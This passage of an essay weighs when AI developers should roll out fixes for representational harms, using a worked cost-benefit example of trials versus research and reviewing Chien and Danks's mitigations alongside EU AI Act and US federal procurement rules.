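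A small trial is better still. The developer gives the change to a tenth of users for one period, with an expected loss of 0.2 (a tenth of −2). If the trial shows whether the change helps, the developer can use it in the remaining nine periods only if it does. That has an expected value of 0.6 × 9 × 10 = 54, which brings the total to 53.8.

The trial is better because it is faster. Research that took one period would be worth 54, slightly more than the trial, but each further period lowers its value by 6. The comparison doesn't depend much on the 60% chance of success, which nobody would really know. If the chance is $p$, the trial is worth $93p-2$ and the research $70p$, so the trial is better whenever $p$ is above about 9%.

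The developer could also launch the change to everyone, check after one period whether it helps, and withdraw it if it does not. If the damage is −20 a period, this full launch is worth −2 + 54 = 52, slightly less than the trial. If the damage were only −5 a period, the average value of a period of use would rise to 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4. The full launch would then be worth 4 + 54 = 58, more than the trial's 0.4 + 54 = 54.4.

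| Plan | Damage of −20 a period | Damage of −5 a period |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the generator alone | 0 | 0 |
| Adopt irrevocably | −20 | 40 |
| Research for three periods, then decide | 42 | 42 |
| Trial with a tenth of users, then decide | 53.8 | 54.4 |
| Launch to everyone, then decide | 52 | 58 |

The switch happens when damage reaches 15 per period, where using the change has an average value of zero. Below that, running only a small trial is too cautious, because nine in ten users go without a change that is worth having on average.

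### When the trial measures the wrong thing

These figures assume that the developer can tell after one period of use whether the change helps. Suppose instead that the change makes a chatbot write about more women engineers but may also make it describe them in more stereotyped ways, and that the trial measures only how many of the engineers are women. That number rises whether the change helps or does damage, so the developer learns nothing from the trial and the odds stay at 60 to 40.

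A developer who realised this would stop after the trial and lose 0.2. One who trusted the count would launch the change for the other nine periods and could expect a total of −0.2 − 18 = −18.2, almost as bad as adopting it irrevocably. This second developer could still withdraw the change but would see no reason to.

Most tests are neither perfect nor useless. Let $a$ be the chance that the test approves a helpful change and $b$ the chance that it approves a damaging one. If the developer launches whatever the test approves and never checks again, the trial plan is worth

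$$-0.2+54a-72b.$$

A test that is right 90% of the time in both cases gives 41.2, slightly less than the 42 from three periods of conclusive research. The case for trials therefore depends on accurate measurement, and doubts about whether existing tests are valid weaken it. These doubts matter less when a mistake would do little damage. With damage of −5, even a developer who launched the change and learned nothing could expect 40.

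A short trial also cannot show slow effects. A month is long enough to find out whether the pictures changed as intended, but not whether more girls came to consider a career in surgery.

### Who pays, and who can switch it off

The table shows that severity, reversibility and information all matter. Reversibility matters most when damage is severe. With damage of −20, being able to withdraw the change after one period is worth 72.

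The totals do not show who is harmed by a mistake. A change could be worth +10 overall because millions of people gain slightly, even though one small religious minority is seriously harmed. A trial could easily miss this harm, because if the minority makes up 1% of users, a trial with 5,000 participants will include only about 50 of its members. The developer should therefore recruit more people from the minority, report their results separately and decide beforehand how much harm to them would stop the launch. Delaying a fix also harms people, and they are often not the same people a failed fix would hurt.

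Letting users see and override a change can justify acting sooner. Suppose a visible switch halves the damage, from −20 to −10 a period, because people who get bad results turn the change off. The average value of a period of use becomes +2, so the full launch is worth 56 and the trial 54.2. Complaints from users who notice the change also help the developer learn. But a switch doesn't protect someone who sees the picture in an advertisement, because only the person who types the prompt can use it.

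### Chien and Danks's mitigations

Chien and Danks doubt that developers can solve the problem by removing or rebalancing content. They argue that removal can hide wrong decisions and drive conversations to more lenient platforms. This objection seems to fit social networks better than photo labels, since users did not switch to another service to get the gorilla tag. Their proposals mostly change how people encounter a system's outputs.

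The first is "seamful" design, which deliberately makes users notice how a system works. A chatbot might offer several candidate answers, remind users that its outputs vary by chance, or ask which range of perspectives they want to see. Chien and Danks accept that this will not prevent all representational harms. Users who are happy with the majority answer may like a seamful system less, and openness achieves little unless somebody has the power to hold the company to account.

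Features that offer several answers are good candidates for early action because they are visible and easy to withdraw. But a few answers from a skewed model are often all alike, so the developer has to make them differ.

Chien and Danks also recommend counter-narratives, stories told from the perspective of people whom a society has oppressed or excluded. Swapping a male robber for a female one would not count. One work they cite pairs a story about current systems of power with one about an imagined alternative. They also cite evidence that counter-narratives in high school had career benefits for minority students in science and technology. Before using counter-narratives, a developer has to decide whether people or models write them, which members of a group to ask when members disagree, and how the stories enter the training data. Offering a counter-narrative as a second answer is much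 easier to reverse than training a model on thousands of them.

Chien and Danks's third proposal is to measure harms and then decide whether to release a system, keep it running or stop it. The results might lead a developer to retrain the model, screen its outputs, block some queries or do nothing. They say companies can no longer plead ignorance. The proposal is close to the specify-first version and has the same difficulty, because they also say that tracing some psychological harms could take decades. In the invented example, research that lasted all ten periods would be worth nothing. If a fix is reversible, it makes more sense to require measurement for keeping it than for trying it.

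They also set conditions on when mitigation is justified, since other moral considerations can outweigh a representational harm. They do not, however, endorse simple cost-benefit analysis. In their example, a company's chatbot uses the wrong pronouns for people, and forcing the company to change the outputs might infringe its freedom of expression.

Chien and Danks want harms judged against a moral baseline of what people are justly entitled to, instead of the status quo. If a model depicts every computer scientist as a white or Asian man, showing a wider range of people may make some white and Asian men less likely to picture themselves in the job. Chien and Danks think those men were not entitled to that advantage, so taking it away may be permissible.

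The invented example measures change from the status quo, so it would count the men's loss as damage. On Chien and Danks's view, some of the −20 might carry little moral weight. Their view is convincing for an all-male set of pictures, which is also inaccurate. But developers who can decide which losses count could use it to make almost any fix look worthwhile, so they should state the baseline before the trial.

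### Slurs, occupations and weddings

When to act depends on the type of harm. *Generative Discrimination* (Hacker, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes demeaning content, which can do harm in a single output, from inadequate representation, which appears only across many outputs. A developer can recognise demeaning content as soon as someone reports it.

In 2016, Twitter users took less than 24 hours to trick Microsoft's chatbot Tay into posting discriminatory remarks, and Microsoft quickly took it offline. Microsoft was right to act immediately, because the insults were obvious, any delay would have hurt the people insulted, and the company could have put the chatbot back at any time. A developer can also add a slur filter immediately, but should check it for mistakes. If it blocks every slur, it will stop a history teacher from quoting one and a gay writer from using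 a word that he and his friends have reclaimed. The developer should tell users when the filter has blocked something, let them appeal, and have people from the affected groups read a sample of the blocked replies within weeks.

When a generator draws nearly all doctors as men, the developer has to choose a target before fixing anything. Still, if it never draws a woman as a GP, making some of its GPs women is a mild intervention, and a user who wants a man can ask for one. The lower-damage column of the table seems to apply, so the developer can launch the change to everyone and monitor it.

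A rule that varies the sex and race of everyone in every picture is riskier. Gemini, for example, depicted German soldiers from the Second World War as people of color. Such a rule needs a trial that includes historical prompts and checks what the women in the pictures are doing as well as how many there are. The developer should also publish the target.

Suppose a user asks for an image of a Sikh wedding and gets a couple at a church altar. This is clearly an error, and the developer can correct it as soon as someone familiar with Sikh weddings points it out. The bride's clothing is harder to get right, because Sikhs in Punjab, Nairobi and Vancouver may marry in different styles and disagree about which is proper.

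Training the model on one approved version of a wedding would be a poor response. It would be hard to undo and would harm members of the group who marry differently, and an ordinary test would probably miss that harm because few testers would know what to look for. It is worth waiting for consultation here, provided the developer asks people from several places, generations and sides of any dispute. Meanwhile, the generator can vary the clothes and settings or ask the user a question, since neither requires retraining.

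### What European law requires

Legal rules narrow these choices. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, sets different rules for different levels of risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices, and stereotyping is not among them. The ninth prohibition, which takes effect in December 2026, covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or that generate sexually explicit or intimate content without consent, such as "nudification" apps, so developers of these apps cannot wait for more research on the harm.

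The Act's high-risk category includes many uses that can lead to allocative harm, such as sorting CVs and scoring credit applications. An illustration of a doctor does not fall into this category merely because it is stereotyped. The rules for high-risk systems have also been delayed. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), some now start in December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products start in August 2028. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act regulates too much, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amending law mostly gave Brussels more time.

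The rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, are more relevant to chatbots and image generators. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Providers must document their models and publish summaries of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address certain large-scale risks, including threats to fundamental rights.

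Freedom from discrimination is a fundamental right in the EU, so a regulator could argue that stereotyping across billions of outputs falls under that duty, though it is uncertain whether the argument would succeed. The general-purpose code of practice, published in 2025, gives providers one way to show that they comply with the Act, but it is voluntary, so it cannot by itself oblige a company to correct stereotyped images of doctors. A separate voluntary code, with more than 180 signatories, covers the Act's transparency requirements.

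Those requirements also began to apply in August 2026. Chatbots must disclose that they are AI, and generated images must carry a label and a machine-readable mark. Users can tell from the label that a pictured surgeon is not real, but not that a developer has adjusted who gets drawn as a surgeon, so they lack information that would help them judge or reject a mitigation.

Older European laws against discrimination and harassment may apply too. Hacker and colleagues find that the categories in these laws sometimes fit generated content badly, especially when the problem is a pattern across outputs. They propose making the companies that build a system and those that deploy it jointly liable for discriminatory output. If legislators adopted that proposal, delaying mitigation would become more expensive for both.

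### American rules on federal purchases

The main American rule restricts mitigation more than waiting, but it applies only to products that the federal government buys. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and give priority to historical accuracy. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into outputs, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

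The order counts "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as part of the ideology it opposes. It cites an unnamed model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers. A hidden instruction to diversify every picture would therefore be risky in a product sold to an agency. A setting the user chooses would be much safer, and an instruction the vendor discloses probably would be too.

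A skew that a model absorbs from its data is harder to challenge under the neutrality principle, because nobody encoded it on purpose. The truth-seeking principle applies whether or not the skew was intended. A chatbot that told a federal employee that nearly all American doctors were men would be wrong, and correcting it should raise no difficulty.

In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies carry out such orders, issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It required new contracts for language models to include the principles and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Vendors must supply basic documents and a way for users to report violations. Agencies may also ask for the results of bias tests, the instructions given to the model and any changes made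 to comply with another government's rules. A company that changed its model to comply with EU rules might therefore have to disclose this to a US agency.

For image generators, agencies need only use the guidance "where practicable". National security systems are exempt, although the guidance encourages agencies to apply it to them. The guidance lapses in December 2027 unless the office decides otherwise.

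Agencies have since written the principles into their own rules, with different wording. The Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter in May on including them in new orders for language models. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that on 20 October the Pentagon told its purchasing officials that compliance was mandatory and gave them contract templates they can adapt to the risk of each purchase.

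The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government, adopted a less strict contract clause that took effect on 19 October. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause drops the ban on partisan or ideological judgements and most mentions of "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately. The government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time. The clause does not cover AI that contractors use only internally, and formal rulemaking is still to come, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

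The clause also affects how developers release fixes. A contractor has seven days to report a change that materially increases bias or reduces the truthfulness of outputs. A developer that changed how its model depicts people without first testing the result would not know whether it had anything to report.
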